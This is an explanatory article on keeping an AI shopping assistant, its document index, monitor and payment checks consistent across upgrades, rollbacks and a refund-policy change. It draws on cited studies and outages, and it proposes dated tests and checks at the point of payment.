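A rollback has to restore parts that work together. Restoring the old embedding model without its index would recreate the mismatch from the previous upgrade. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) lists four ways a careless upgrade can fail: loss of a working rollback, broken interfaces, rules that don't cover the new version's actions, and worse behaviour.

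However, the shop must not restore everything. If it finds a fault in the new model on Tuesday and returns to Friday's complete release, it also brings back the 30-day refund policy. It needs Friday's software with Tuesday's documents, which requires an index of the current documents built with the old embedding model. The shop will have that index ready only if it keeps updating the old index for a few days after a switch. Qdrant's procedure stops those updates at the switch, so a team that follows it would have to copy any later edits into the old index before using it again.

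A rollback can also change the effect of an approved action. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) studied GitHub's software that lets models create code repositories. When a request does not specify who may see the repository, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. If an operator rolls back from 1.4 to 1.3 while such a request is waiting for approval, the request creates a public repository, even though its text still matches what the person approved. In a related test with an invented tool, all 12 requests held during an update took on the updated version's meaning.

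The researchers then held six requests while they retired version 1.4. Three included an instruction to make the repository private, and three left it to the default.

| Rule for waiting requests | "Private" stated | Left to the default | Requests needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | 0 of 3 completed | 0 of 3 completed | 6 |
| Allow the other version | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 completed, all public | 0 |
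| Check each request's effect | 3 of 3 completed | 0 of 3 completed | 3 |

Checking each request's effect gave the best result, but someone has to write and review a description of what each tool does. On one machine, tying each request to its original version added about 0.03 milliseconds, and a final check just before the action typically added another 0.3. When several servers shared the records, the full system added about 10 milliseconds. With 32 requests at once, it processed requests at 62.7% of the rate of an unprotected system. For a small shop, asking for approval again is simpler. The shop should also have the assistant state every detail in a request, such as the amount and the card, because requests that stated "private" meant the same thing in both versions.

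### When a part is late or too old

Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 in which two versions of its software responded differently to the same bad file (Cloudflare, 2025). The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visit is to come from a bot, and the model needs a configuration file that a database regenerates every five minutes. During a gradual change to the database's servers, the updated ones produced a file that was too large, while the others still produced good ones. The network therefore failed and recovered several times, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

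Cloudflare's newer software returned errors, so visitors could not reach the sites. The older software kept running but gave every visit a score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots also blocked people. The main problem lasted about three hours, until engineers installed an earlier file. Neither version kept using the previous good file, which was only minutes old and would probably have worked.

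What the shop should do about a late or outdated part depends mainly on whether it can undo the effect.

| Problem | If the effect can be undone | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy passage is too old | Read the live page, or answer with the passage's date and a warning | Don't pay until the current rule is available |
| Monitor does not respond | Show product advice and check it later | Hold the payment |
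| Monitor is older than the model | Continue, with a person checking a sample | Require human approval |

A warning should be specific, for example "our policy at 08:20 allowed 30 days, so please confirm before you post the kettle". Customers will probably stop reading a general warning that appears on every answer.

*Mingbird* (2026) describes similar rules in software that runs agents on a personal computer. The software blocks commands that would destroy the system, and users cannot override this. Before uninstalling a program or deleting a folder and its contents, it asks the user, or refuses if no one is present. It also asks about files in sensitive locations, and in an unattended session it refuses if it gets no answer within 120 seconds.

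A fallback also needs a limit on how old its data can be. Google warns that after a failed switch to a backup site, jobs may keep processing stale data and pass wrong results to everything that depends on them.

### Testing for mismatch

A test set with one fixed answer per question cannot detect staleness. The test set for *VersionRAG* uses software documentation from many releases, and 60% of its questions require the right version. The shop can write questions whose answers changed on known dates and run them with the clock set before and after each change. The answer to "Can I return a kettle after 20 days?" should be yes on Sunday and no at 09:01 on Monday. Testing both dates also catches a system that applies the new rule too early.

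The live system also needs a test. Google suggests using test accounts whose correct results are known in advance. The shop could keep a fake order that is always 20 days old and ask about it every ten minutes. On Monday, this check would have revealed the wrong answer by 09:10.

The shop can test its alarms and fallbacks by delaying updates on purpose. In a copy of the system, it could delay the index update by a day, leave the old limit in the monitor and check that payments stop. Google stages planned outages for a similar reason. AWS twice missed faults because its tests never ran the old and new versions together. In one case the test environment had a single server, and in the other AWS updated all the test servers at once. AWS now updates half the servers, then the rest, and then reverses the process. The conference talk *Upgrade failures in distributed systems* (2022) recommends keeping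 mixed versions running for as long as possible and causing failures during both the upgrade and the rollback.

These tests can be simple. Zhang and colleagues found that running two consecutive versions could expose more than 80% of the failures they studied, and that the developers' existing tests could trigger more than 70%. Their tool found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. Chameleon's *UpFuzz* describes a newer tool that looks for data-format errors during upgrades.

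The shop can also replay last week's questions through a new release with payments switched off. It has to restore the date and the policy in effect when each question was asked, or correct answers will look like errors. A replay can't show how customers would have responded to different answers, so it works better for single questions than for long conversations.

### The refund change, hour by hour

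Suppose the managers decide on the 14-day limit at 08:00 on Monday but don't want to publish it until 09:00. The table compares the original shop with one that follows these practices and checks its documents at 20 minutes past each hour.

| Time | Without the practices | With the practices |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 08:00 | Nobody prepares | Staff enter policy version 10 with a start time of 09:00 and test it with dated questions; the monitor can apply both versions |
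| 08:40 | The assistant sends the £140 coffee machine refund for approval | The same, with version 9 in the log |
| 09:00 | Only the policy page changes | Payments, monitor and review screen switch to version 10; the assistant stops using cached answers from version 9 |
| 09:10 | Customers who ask hear "30 days" | The version numbers differ, so the assistant reads the live page |
| 09:25 | The index still has the old page | The index has the new page |
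| 09:30 | A reviewer approves the coffee machine and the money goes out | The review screen shows the new limit, and the database would reject the payment anyway |
| 10:15 | The assistant pays £60 for a 25-day-old order | The database rejects the payment |
| 11:00 | An engineer updates the monitor | Nothing left to do |
| 14:00 | The kettle customer gets an offer and then a refusal | She hears that the 14 days have passed |
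| 16:00 | A reviewer finds the £60 payment too late | Staff search the log for customers who were told "30 days" before the change |
| Tue 04:00 | The index gets the new page | Nothing left to do |
| Tue 10:00 | The last old cached answers expire | Nothing left to do |

The original shop pays out £200 against its own rule and breaks a written promise. At 40 refund questions a day, it also gives about 32 stale answers before the index changes on Tuesday. The second shop avoids these errors at some cost:

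| Practice | What it prevents or makes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release record and log | Staff can find customers who relied on the old rule | Storage, and more customer data to protect |
| Freshness target | The index is out of date for 25 minutes instead of 19 hours | About 24p a day for hourly checks |
| Version numbers | Wrong answers during those 25 minutes and from the cache | An extra database read per answer, and slower replies while the cache refills |
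| Release order | Two hours with the old limit in the monitor | Preparation before the change, and two deployments for a new format |
| Check at payment | Both wrong refunds | No refunds while the policy database is down |
| Dated questions and test orders | A faulty version 10 going live unnoticed | Staff time to write and maintain them |

The coffee machine customer was eligible when he made his request. If the managers think it unfair to refuse him, they can apply version 10 only to requests received after 09:00, since the log records the time of each request.

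A small shop might not need all of these practices for a rule that changes once a month. The check at payment would have stopped both wrong refunds on its own, so the shop should add it first. Version numbers should come next, because without them the assistant would keep promising refunds that the database rejects.
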